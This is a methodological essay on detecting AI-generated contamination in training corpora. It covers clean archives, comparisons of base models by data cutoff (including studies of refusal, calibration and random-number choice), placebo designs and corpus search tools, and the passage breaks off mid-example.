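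Project Gutenberg offers free electronic copies of books, most of them published in 1930 or earlier. No language model wrote these books, so they are the safest text on the list, but they are also the least like the modern web. They are a poor test for detectors because famous books appear many times in training data, which makes them very predictable to language models, and detectors such as Binoculars treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing. Downloading only the book files avoids the website's own pages, which now include catalogue summaries labelled as automatically generated.

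Much larger collections of old books exist. Willison describes Common Corpus, a collection from the French company PleIAs. It contains 2.0 trillion tokens, of which 927 billion come from public-domain books, newspapers and Wikisource. The rest includes code, academic papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, all of which people keep adding to. An open licence doesn't show when a text was written, so a researcher would have to select documents by date.

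The Arctic Code Vault is a copy of public software repositories that GitHub took on 2 February 2020, printed on film and stored in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. The copy predates Copilot, GitHub's code-writing assistant, which GitHub began testing in June 2021. A cutoff at the end of 2021 is therefore a little late for code. The film is hardly practical as training data, so a researcher would more likely take old versions of the same repositories from a server. The dates there are weak evidence, because the programmer's computer supplies the date of each change and the programmer can set it to anything.

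### What wordfreq can and cannot supply

wordfreq is a programming library by Robyn Speer that gives the frequency of words in more than 40 languages, up to about 2021. It looks like exactly what a test of distributional fidelity needs. The way it calculates the frequencies limits what it can be used for, though.

Speer's *wordfreq* takes its counts from Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web text, Twitter and Reddit, plus an extra word list for Chinese. Some of these are much older than 2021. The book counts come from a 2012 release, for example, and part of the news from 2014. For each word, the method drops the sources with the highest and lowest frequency and averages the rest, then rescales the list to add up to 1. If a slang word appears 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 times per million words in six sources and 90 times per million on Twitter, the method drops the 2 and the 90 and gives 5.2 per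 million before rescaling, where a plain average would give 16.9. This sensibly keeps one odd source from distorting a general word list. But a base model trained mostly on social media could reproduce the word frequencies of its corpus perfectly and still look badly wrong when compared with wordfreq.

wordfreq is worse for numbers. It counts single digits separately, but it groups longer numbers by their shape and estimates each one's frequency from its first digit and whether it looks like a year. It therefore gives 90210, a famous Beverly Hills postcode, the same frequency as 92222. It also can't distinguish 42 from 47, although some chatbots in Jang and colleagues' tests chose 42 most often as a "random" number and others chose 47. Its count for 7 includes every 7 in a date, a price or a football score.

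wordfreq is still a good reference for how common ordinary words were before chatbots, and it is available to anyone. Speer announced the end of updates in a statement that jmason.ie (2024) was quoting by September 2024. 404 Media put the decision down to AI spam. The statement itself, Speer's *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, does begin there: Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021, and cites a report that ChatGPT's liking for "delve" had raised the word's overall frequency about tenfold. It goes on to say that Twitter, now X, no longer provides its raw data and that Reddit sells its archives at a price few can pay. Speer also no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI. So even a perfect filter for generated text would not have brought wordfreq back, because two of its main sources had closed.

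### Checking an archive

Low-background steel can become contaminated long after it was made, for instance when a welder uses rods containing thorium. Old text can also become contaminated after it was written, so the date of the original is only the first thing to check.

The cutoff applies to the date of capture because other date stamps are easy to change, as Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. Capture dates can also mislead, because the Wayback Machine sometimes assembles a page from parts captured on different days. Text that a script loads separately may therefore be newer than the page around it.

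*Checksums.* A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same checksum. The researcher should record a checksum for every file on the day of download and publish the list, so that others can confirm they have the same copy. Showing that a file was unaltered before that day requires a checksum that somebody else recorded earlier, or matching copies that institutions have held separately. A commenter in the discussion of Graham-Cumming's site wished that people had been "cryptographically timestamping all data available in ~2015". Few did, but Common Crawl stores a checksum with each captured page, and Wikimedia publishes checksums for its dumps.

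Archives often hold text extracted from an older original, such as a web page's code or a scanned book. If a developer recently repeated the extraction with a language model, the model may have "corrected" spelling, modernised phrases or filled in words it couldn't read. PleIAs, for instance, has published language models for correcting scanned text. The researcher should take a few hundred documents, extract the text again from the page code or scans with a program that contains no language model, and compare the two versions line by line. Scanning errors in only one version are expected, but whole phrases that appear in the archive's version and not in the scan are a reason to reject it. Collections of historical books also tend to contain modern introductions and notes, which have caused trouble for people training models on them.

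An archive that ends in 2021 should not contain the word "ChatGPT", the names of later models or stock phrases in which a chatbot introduces itself. Searching for these takes little effort and finds the text that would do the most harm to a test of chatbot-like behaviour. Comparing the archive's word frequencies with those in wordfreq is less sensitive. If "delve" is ten times as common in generated text as in human writing, an archive with 1 percent generated text would contain the word only 9 percent more often than a clean one, and ordinary differences between genres are much larger.

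*Reading a sample.* Readers often can't tell generated text by its style, so they should spend their time on each document's dates, origin and processing. The size of the sample determines what a clean result is worth. If a fraction e of documents is contaminated, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the approximate rule

e < 3 / n

A researcher who checks 300 documents and finds nothing wrong can say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the archive is contaminated in a way the check would catch. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 documents. Even 0.1 percent may be too high for prompts in chat format, so it is also worth reading every document that looks like a conversation with an assistant.

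### Who should hold clean text

Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers at Cambridge and several German institutions, want the law to protect access to text from before 2022. Their argument starts from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output stop reproducing the rarer things in their data. In their example, 1 percent of people in a town wear red hats. A random sample of 20 people will contain no red hats about 82 percent of the time, and a model trained on such a sample may never include one in its output. If that output becomes part of the next sample, red hats get rarer still. Companies that collected data before 2022 would avoid this problem, but new companies could not, however much they spent.

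This argument is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Anyone can download the old Common Crawl snapshots, so a newcomer already has more clean web text than most researchers could use. But only the large platforms have the email, private messages and other text that people typed into them. How much damage contamination does in practice is also unclear. Commenters on Graham-Cumming's post objected that developers routinely train small models on the output of larger ones with good results. Burden and colleagues accept that the size of the effect is uncertain, but argue for acting as a precaution because the harm would be hard to undo. The scientific case for keeping clean text is stronger, because researchers need it to find out whether contamination matters at all.

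The group thinks European competition law offers newcomers little help. To get data from a company, a claimant has to show that the company is dominant, that it abuses its position by withholding the data, and that it has no good reason for doing so, such as privacy or copyright. These cases take years, and few start-ups can wait that long. The group instead proposes a "data trustee", an independent body that would store old text, keep adding text that it can verify as human, and charge commercial users, while possibly giving non-commercial researchers free access.

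Burden and colleagues suggest that data from 2024 might still be clean enough for training. It may be for a commercial model, but by Visokay and colleagues' figures, the AI-generated share of web pages rose from about 6 to 11 percent that year, so the data can't serve as a clean baseline for a control. The group also suggests letting users train on sensitive data without receiving a copy. That protects privacy, but researchers who can't read the text can't carry out most of the checks above. The group also worries that someone could hack a central store or deliberately contaminate it. Independent copies and published checksums would at least make tampering visible.

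Access to existing archives is getting harder. Fortune (2026) cites a count by *Wired* of 241 sites that block the Internet Archive's crawler, including 23 news organisations such as the *New York Times* and *USA Today*. Publishers fear that AI companies will use the Wayback Machine to get articles they would otherwise have to license. Graham calls this fear understandable but unfounded, and in *Wayback Machine Director* he describes the archive as "collateral damage" in a fight between other parties. Blocking the crawler doesn't remove pages that the Archive saved before 2022, but it keeps later pages out. Researchers need recent human writing to separate changes in subject matter from contamination, and professional journalism with a trustworthy capture date would be a good source of it.

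Graham has also been working on the opposite kind of archive. According to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content (Including Google's AI Overviews)*, his team writes hundreds of questions a day based on the news, puts them to chatbots, and saves the questions and answers. *Ask Me Twice* (Graham, 2026) describes plans to put more kinds of question to many chatbots on a regular schedule. A control can use this archive alongside clean text, though not in place of it. Clean text gives an estimate of what people write in some context, and dated chatbot answers give an estimate of what the chatbots of a particular month would have written there. A perfect predictor's answer has to lie between the two. The archived answers only loosely match the chatbot text that gets published, because people choose which answers to publish and often edit them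 first. A researcher interested in random numbers would also have to persuade the Internet Archive to ask chatbots for them.

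## Comparing released models by data cutoff

Training a model on an archive of old text is expensive, but developers did much the same thing without meaning to whenever they released a base model before chatbots were common. Many of these models are still free to download. A researcher can give them the same prompts as newer base models and compare the answers, which for models of up to about 10 billion parameters takes one graphics card and little time. The procedure has five steps:

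1. Pick base models from both sides of the dividing date, preferably several on each side.
2. Confirm where the training text of each model ends.
3. Match the models as closely as possible on parameters and training tokens.
4. Fix the prompts and the scoring rule before looking at any output, and use them unchanged for every model.
5. Add a placebo test, which resembles the main test but which generated text should not affect.

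Released models with different data cutoffs are hard to match on other properties. Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B are close in size, but Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens and Meta trained LLaMA 1 7B on 1 trillion. Size can also affect results. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave less uniform answers than the one with 8 billion when asked for a random integer. A researcher who compared a small old model with a large new one could mistake an effect of size for an effect of the data cutoff.

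### Where a model's training text ends

A model's release date is the easiest evidence to get. If the weights are downloadable, the training text can't be newer than the release, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, though the release date is less reliable for models offered only through a company's own interface. GPT-J came out in 2021, so ChatGPT can't have written any of its training text. LLaMA 1 and Pythia were trained on older text but came out in early 2023, so their release dates alone can't rule out text from ChatGPT. For these models, the researcher has to look up the dates of the crawls and other collections in the corpus.

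Developers often state a single cutoff date, but the text a model predicts best can be years older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call the date of that text the effective cutoff. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss, so lower values mean better predictions. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the measurements and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

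| Model | Latest text in the corpus | Wikipedia version the model predicts best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA 1 | Crawls to 2020, Wikipedia to August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| Falcon trained on web text only | February 2023 | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama shows why an early effective cutoff doesn't prove that a corpus is clean. Its developers included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus are older versions, most of which came from the web crawls. Because the corpus contains more of Wikipedia's 2019 wording than of its newer wording, the model predicts the 2019 wording better. This effective cutoff, years before ChatGPT's release, would suggest that the corpus is clean, but it contains pages that Common Crawl captured after the release.

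A model's effective cutoff for a source depends on when most copies of that source date from, but whether the model can serve as a control depends on the latest text in its corpus, even if there is little of it. Excluding a website does little to keep its text out, because other sites copy its pages. Falcon's developers left out wikipedia.org, but the model still learned Wikipedia articles from other sites.

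News articles are a better probe for late text because publishers add new ones every month and rarely change old ones. Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For the models whose crawls ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected. Researchers can repeat this test with articles from 2021 onward to look for leakage, meaning text in the corpus from after the intended cutoff. The test would catch a large leak, but a leak of 0.1 percent would hardly change the curve, so a result showing no leakage can't replace documentation of what the developer put in.

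The newer models need much less checking, because their training corpora only have to contain plenty of text from after the dividing date.

### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

The closest comparison to this design is *Base LLMs refuse too* (September 2024), which tested three base models and their chat versions. Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data from before ChatGPT's release. Its other sources, such as books and code, are a small part of the mix and unlikely to contain chatbot refusals.

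The researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They always took the model's most probable next token and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90 percent. Both refused 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing everything.

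LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Given the average across all three models, the two newer ones must also have averaged about half, so the results show no clear gap between old and new models. There could still be a modest gap, because with 100 requests per model, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The replies did differ in style. LLaMA 1 often refused in a short, blunt sentence, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising explanations. Many refusals from the two newer base models read much like a chatbot's. A comparison of the models' internal workings was consistent with this, since chat training seemed to strengthen what the newer base models already did and to change more in LLaMA 1.

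So a base model can learn to refuse without reading any chatbot text. That isn't very surprising, because people turned down requests long before 2022, and a human assistant asked to help with a crime would often say no. Chatbot text is still a good candidate for explaining the way newer base models refuse.

### Problems with the refusal comparison

The scoring rule is more likely to count refusals that sound like a chatbot. It counts "As an AI" but presumably not "No way" or "Are you out of your mind?", which a person might well write. Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals for this reason. If the rule misses more refusals in old models than in new ones, it creates a gap that looks like contamination. It would be better to have readers judge separately whether each reply refuses and whether it sounds like a chatbot, without knowing which model wrote it.

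The prompts also differed between models. Qwen received its own chat template, the fixed labels that mark each speaker's turn in its chat version. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own template, so the researchers added colons and changed one speaker's label from "model" to "assistant". LLaMA 1 received plain labels for a user and an assistant. The researchers left out Vicuna's system prompt, an introduction describing a conversation with a helpful and polite AI assistant, to avoid giving the base model too many hints.

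A check posted in the discussion below the article shows how much such choices matter. EleutherAI trained Pythia 12B on the Pile, a public corpus with no text from after 2020. The model refused 13 percent of the harmful requests when prompted with plain labels, and all of them when prompted with Vicuna's two-sentence system prompt. Many of these refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning that the model replied that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out.

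Both Pythia figures come from one model and one clean corpus, so the prompt alone moved the result by 87 percentage points. A 20-point gap between an old model and a new one would therefore mean very little if it were measured with a single prompt. Researchers should run several prompts on every model and report the range. They should also count replies that neither refuse nor comply. Pythia often wrote nonsense, so it didn't necessarily comply with the 87 percent of requests it didn't refuse under plain labels.

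The commenters' objections about synthetic data in Qwen and safety filtering in Gemma 2 apply here too. The evidence about Qwen comes from a report on Qwen2, so it is only a reasonable guess that Qwen 1.5 had the same kind of pretraining mix. That mix would explain why the Qwen base model handled a chat template without trouble. If the guess is right, Qwen's chatbot-like refusals may come from text its developers added on purpose, and comparing models by date can't distinguish this from contamination.

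One commenter argued that filtering explained Gemma 2's refusals better than leaked ChatGPT text did, but later withdrew the claim because LLaMA 1 also refused, which suggested a cause in ordinary training data. The withdrawal probably went too far, since filtering could still have raised Gemma 2's refusal rate or changed the style of its refusals.

LLaMA 1 raises the opposite problem, because it may be a weaker model. Its replies were often poor, and sometimes it only repeated the instruction. A weak model might write short, blunt refusals because it writes everything that way. If LLaMA 1's answers to the harmless requests are just as short and blunt, its style of refusing is probably not a sign that its training data lacked chatbot text.

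The base version of Llama 2 7B falls between the two groups. Its stated cutoff is September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release but after OpenAI's instruction-following models had come into use. A note added to the article credits earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that this model also refuses.

### Calibration in old and new models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The paper appeared in July 2022, so none of the training text can have come from ChatGPT. On multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, the probabilities that the largest models gave to each option closely matched how often that option was correct. Calibration generally improved with model size, and also improved when the prompt included solved examples.

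Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" was enough to spoil the calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't improve its performance. A model can therefore be badly calibrated on some questions even without chatbot output in its training data.

Earlier models did worse. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered "a relatively emphatic no". GPT-2 is a base model in the sense used here, but T5 and BART are not, because they learned to restore damaged text instead of continuing it. Clean training text evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration.

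The newer models are the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be mostly well calibrated when answering directly. The model reports they cite date from 2023 or later, so these models apparently all postdate ChatGPT. In date order, the three studies show calibration improving while the amount of generated text on the web grew.

The difference in calibration error between the two studies is not meaningful and doesn't show that generated text helps, because almost everything else changed too, including the measurement. Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 written answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The findings on model size also conflict, since Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between a base model's calibration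 and its capability.

Even a better comparison would probably reveal little with the same kind of question, because chatbots and people mostly agree on facts such as the capital of France. Where P_human and P_generated are nearly equal, their mixture hardly depends on the generated share, so contamination leaves the model's answers almost unchanged. Questions about common misconceptions would be a better test, because many people repeat these misconceptions and chatbots tend to correct them. The questions would have to be new, because newer models may have seen the existing collections during training.

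Several studies compare calibration before and after chat training, which is a different question. Kadavath and colleagues found that their chat-trained models looked badly miscalibrated until they raised the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are calibrated. In that report, GPT-4's base and chat versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so any difference in their calibration on such questions is more likely to come from their confidence than from what they know.

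The base and chat versions of a model share a pretraining corpus, so comparing them can't show the effect of a later data cutoff. GPT-4 can't serve as a clean model because OpenAI gives no details of how it constructed the model's training dataset.

### Random numbers, and which models were clean

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* has the same limit, because West and Potts tested only Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, and tuned versions of it. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came closer to uniform than the tuned versions, but they too gave 7 more often than any other number. West and Potts suggest that the preference may begin in the base model and that post-training makes it stronger. Their data can't show whether the base model learned it from people or from chatbots.

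Their second test is better suited to a comparison by cutoff. When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the base models repeated numbers about as often as a true random generator does. The tuned versions mostly avoided repeats, as people do. Base models might not avoid them because the web also contains lottery results and program output, in which repeats are common. If contamination affects this behavior, newer base models should repeat numbers less often than older ones.

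The table sorts the base models in these studies by whether ChatGPT could have written any of their training text.

| Base models | Tested for | Training text ends | ChatGPT text possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Calibration | By 2019 | No |
| Pythia 12B | Refusals | 2020 | No |
| Anthropic's models of 2022 | Calibration | By July 2022 | No |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Refusals | Crawls 2020, Wikipedia August 2022 | Very unlikely |
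| Llama 2 7B | Refusals | September 2022, as stated | Not if the stated date is right |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B | Refusals | After ChatGPT's release | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Random numbers | After ChatGPT's release | Yes |
| Nakkiran and colleagues' models | Calibration | Apparently after ChatGPT's release | Yes |

Only GPT-2 and Pythia clearly meet the stricter cutoff at the end of 2021. Refusals are the only behaviour in the table that a single team tested in models from before and after ChatGPT's release, and that team changed the prompt between models. None of the calibration or random-number studies described here gives the same test to both clean and newer base models.

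A direct test of random-number choices would take little effort, because Ansari's method needs only a model's weights, and those of GPT-J and Pythia are public. If these older models prefer 7 about as strongly as the newer ones that Ansari tested, chatbot text isn't needed to explain the preference.

### Placebo tests and difference-in-differences

A newer model may do worse on a test for reasons unrelated to generated text, such as a new tokenizer. A placebo test estimates how much of the change comes from such general causes. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another.

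Suppose that a researcher measures the error of an old and a new base model on two sets of prompts. Generated text might affect the answers to the target prompts, but it shouldn't affect the answers to the placebo prompts. The numbers are invented:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target error | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Placebo error | 0.05 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| Difference | | | +0.04 |

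The target error rose by 0.08, but the placebo error rose by 0.04, so only 0.04 of the rise can be attributed to generated text. This assumes parallel change, meaning that without generated text, the target error would have risen by the same amount as the placebo error.

That assumption treats general causes as adding to errors. If they multiply errors instead, the 1.8-fold rise in the placebo error implies that the target error would have risen from 0.04 to 0.072 without generated text. The remaining effect is then 0.048. The two estimates are close here, but they can differ widely when the old model's errors on the two sets are very different.

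The placebo prompts should match the target prompts in format, length and difficulty, and the researcher should score both in the same way. People and chatbots should also answer the placebo prompts alike, so that the share of AI-generated text in the training data doesn't change the mix of answers it contains. The researcher can check this in advance by giving the placebo prompts to several chatbots and comparing their answers with human text from before 2022.

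If generated text affects the placebo a little, the method subtracts part of the effect it is supposed to measure. In the example, if generated text caused 0.01 of the rise in placebo error, the general change was only 0.03 and the true effect was 0.05.

The harmless requests in *Base LLMs refuse too* show that models don't refuse everything, but they would make a poor placebo for this calculation. Models refuse only 3 percent of them, so the rate can hardly fall, and a general tendency to refuse more might show up only on borderline requests.

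To check for parallel change, a researcher can run both tests on two clean models that differ in other ways. GPT-J and LLaMA 1 7B are similar in size, but Meta trained LLaMA 1 on more than twice as many tokens. If the target and placebo errors change by different amounts between these two models, something other than chatbot text caused the difference, and it may also affect the comparison between the old and new models.

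*Counting models.* Each of the four errors in the example is an estimate. If each has a standard error of 0.01, the result has a standard error of 0.02 and a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.08. More prompts would narrow the interval but would not account for differences between models, which can be large, as Ansari's results for the Qwen2.5 series showed.

Suppose the gap between target and placebo error varies between models on the same side of the date with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researcher would need about 13 models on each side to reduce the margin of error to 0.04, the size of the effect in the example. There may not be that many clean base models of similar size and quality. Models of different sizes from one developer don't count as independent, because they usually share a corpus and tokenizer.

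Even a perfect placebo removes only changes that affect both sets of prompts. Safety filtering, for example, changes how often a model refuses harmful requests but may not affect its responses to placebo prompts on other topics. News articles about chatbots have a similarly selective effect. Difference-in-differences would attribute both effects to generated text.

### Base models that name another company as their maker

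Some outputs are useful for comparing models by cutoff because models are unlikely to have learned them from old text. For example, if a base model from a company other than OpenAI completes "I am an AI assistant created by" with "OpenAI", that would suggest it learned from ChatGPT's replies.

The old models are needed here too, because OpenAI was already well known for GPT-3 in 2020, and a model trained on clean text might also guess that OpenAI made it. If clean models guess this in 5 percent of cases and a newer model does in 60 percent, the newer model probably learned it from later text. That text could be chatbot replies that people posted online, replies that the developer collected on purpose, or news articles saying that OpenAI made ChatGPT.

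A longer continuation gives better evidence. A journalist is unlikely to write several sentences in which an assistant introduces itself, lists what it can help with and apologises for its limits. If the model produces such a passage nearly word for word, it has probably seen it many times. This would still be weak evidence of how much of the whole corpus is AI-generated, because a model could learn a passage that people hardly ever write from a tiny share of generated text.

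### What a gap between cutoffs can show

A comparison by cutoff is most conclusive when a clean model shows the behaviour being studied. Pythia and LLaMA 1 refuse harmful requests, so refusal doesn't require contamination. One well-documented clean model is enough to show this, even if it differs from the newer models in size or training.

Contamination could still play a part in newer models despite this result. Gemma 2 could have learned to refuse mostly from chatbot text, even though LLaMA 1 learned it from human-written text. The result also covers only the behaviour that the researcher measured. It shows that clean models refuse, but not that they would do so in long, polite paragraphs that begin with "As an AI".

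If newer models show a behaviour that no clean model shows, they may have learned it from AI-generated text, or the clean models may be too weak to show it. For example, GPT-2 can't do much arithmetic, but this doesn't show that newer models learned arithmetic from chatbots. Before treating the clean models' failure as evidence of contamination, researchers should show that these models can do a task of similar difficulty in the same format.

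A gap between older and newer models could come from contamination, deliberate use of synthetic data, filtering, more training or new subject matter. Comparing more models from the same two periods would not separate these causes, because most newer models differ from the older ones in several of these ways at once.

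## Searching fully documented corpora for the cause

A researcher who knows a model's data cutoff knows when its training text ends, but not what the text contains. The developers of a few model families have also published the training corpus, so researchers can search it for passages that could have taught the model a behaviour, count them, and check where and when they were captured. Pythia, for example, refuses some harmful requests although its corpus predates ChatGPT, and anyone can search that corpus for the human refusals it may have learned from.

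### The open corpora and their models

| Corpus | Models | Tokens | Latest web text | Deliberate synthetic data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 0.34 to 0.39 trillion | 2020 | No | Yes |
| Dolma 1.6 | First OLMo models | 3.1 trillion | February 2023 | No | Yes |
| OLMo 2 Mix | OLMo 2 | About 4 trillion | End of 2022 | In a later training stage | Yes |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | December 2024 | In later training stages | Yes |
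| Common Pile | Comma | Training runs of 1 and 2 trillion | After 2022 | No | Yes |
| FineWeb | Over 70 small test models | 15 trillion | Spring 2024 | No | Yes |

Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developer saved during training. The Pile's size varies because each tokenizer cuts text differently.

The Pile is the only corpus in the table that meets the cutoff at the end of 2021, but the Pythia models trained on it are old. The largest scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, a post by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a newer suite of the same kind with five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, 1,707 checkpoints and open training data. Some of these models trained on about 5 trillion tokens, far more than the Pile contains, so a researcher would have to check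 that text's dates before using Olmicro as a clean control.

Dolma, also from Ai2, takes its web text from 25 Common Crawl snapshots, numbered 2020-05 to 2023-06 (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*). The second number is the week, so the last snapshot dates from early February 2023. Only the last two snapshots include pages captured after ChatGPT's release.

That is still enough to affect predictions for some prompts. Web pages make up 81 percent of Dolma's tokens. Suppose the snapshots are equal in size and 0.5 percent of the text in the last two is generated, roughly the rise in the share of flagged pages in Pew's survey by early 2023. Generated text then makes up about 0.03 percent of the whole corpus. In the invented random-number example, where the context is 400 times as common in generated text, this raises the best prediction for 7 from 30 to 37 percent. Full documentation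 makes this calculation possible, but a fully documented corpus can still contain generated text.

The OLMo 2 pretraining corpus is newer but cleaner in this respect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the corpus takes its web pages from DCLM, a collection that other researchers built from Common Crawl. DCLM uses only snapshots from before 2023. However, its developers selected the pages with a classifier, which introduces another kind of language-model influence.

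Olmo 3 is the best documented family for studying contamination, because its corpus, Dolma 3, reaches the end of 2024. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens of what it calls natural data, followed by a shorter stage called midtraining, which adds 100 billion tokens, including mathematics problems and examples of following instructions. *Open and Shut*, a post on the blog argmin, points out that Ai2 used the language model Qwen to generate some of the later mathematics data and took reasoning traces from GPT-4. Ai2 also used a language model, olmOCR, to extract the text of the academic PDFs in the natural data.

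The Common Pile and FineWeb are more specialised. The Common Pile contains openly licensed and public-domain text. Its developers excluded text generated by language models because of doubts about that text's legal status, but the corpus's web pages can still contain some. FineWeb is pure web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which was built from 96 snapshots, and Hugging Face has since added later ones. Every document is labelled with the name of its snapshot, so a researcher can easily count phrases by date.

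### How the search tools work

Reading through trillions of tokens for each query would take far too long, so search tools prepare an index first. The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that starts there. For the corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
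5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. A search for "to be" finds entries 5 and 6, so the count is 2. The program finds the first match by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps even with 4.6 trillion entries. The count is exact, and the program returns it almost instantly.

OLMoTrace builds on infini-gram and starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

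1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A run can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which are mostly long or contain rare words. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
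4. It merges overlapping runs, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

Steps 1 to 3 took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. GPT-4o gave the first document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

OLMoTrace is useful for finding leads but not for counting matches, because it shows at most ten documents per run, however many the corpus contains. Step 2 can also hide contamination, because it favours runs with rare words and a chatbot's stock phrases consist of common ones. It may drop "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and keep a run containing an unusual name. Querying infini-gram directly works better for such phrases.

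Ai2 launched OLMoTrace for chat models, and Willison quotes its announcement that the tool also works with Olmo 3. The tool searches post-training data along with the rest of the training data, which is another complication for base models. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes an example from Ai2 in which the tool traced a model's wrong claim about its knowledge cutoff to fine-tuning examples. The base version wasn't trained on those examples, so a researcher explaining a base model has to discard such matches.

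Both tools find only exact matches, so a different capital letter or a curly apostrophe is enough to hide a passage. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method on passages of 7 tokens, because most of these contained no changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the other method on a measure of how near the top each ranked the true source.

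Fuzzy search, which accepts words that differ by a few letters, can catch some variation. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, used the search program Elasticsearch to build an index that supports it for the training data of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. The index also allows queries that combine terms, such as pages with "sorry" and "language model" but not "ChatGPT". It covers 8.6 of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the training data, so a search that finds nothing still leaves more than two fifths of the data unchecked. Searching by meaning would also catch paraphrases, but it takes too much computation for trillions of tokens, according to the slides for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

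### From a behaviour to a count

The researcher should first describe the behaviour in a form that a program can count, such as "begins its reply with 'As an AI'" rather than "sounds like a chatbot". The description should include the prompts and the number of samples. The researcher should also list the spelling variants to search for before the first search, because almost any behaviour will have some match in several trillion tokens.

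The researcher then searches for each phrase and its near matches and reads a random sample of the results, because many pages containing "As an AI language model" are articles or jokes about chatbots. With a sample of 100 matches, the estimated fraction that are real chatbot replies has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

The researcher then sorts the matching documents by source and date and uses a detector to estimate the share of generated text in each group, correcting for the detector's errors on old documents from the same source. Weighting each group's share by its token count gives the share for the whole corpus. Large sources dominate this figure, so even if language models had written a tenth of the Wikipedia text in Dolma, that text would add only about 0.014 percentage points.

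Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each FineWeb snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stayed online for ten years can appear dozens of times, and each copy counts here. They had first tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, starting from the newest. This deleted up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest snapshots and would have made many old pages look recent. Some developers also train on a corpus more than once. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on its corpus about one and a half times, according to *OLMo-Detect*.

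The counts can then be compared with the model's output. Suppose a search finds 4,000 places where someone picks a random number from 1 to 10, with these invented results:

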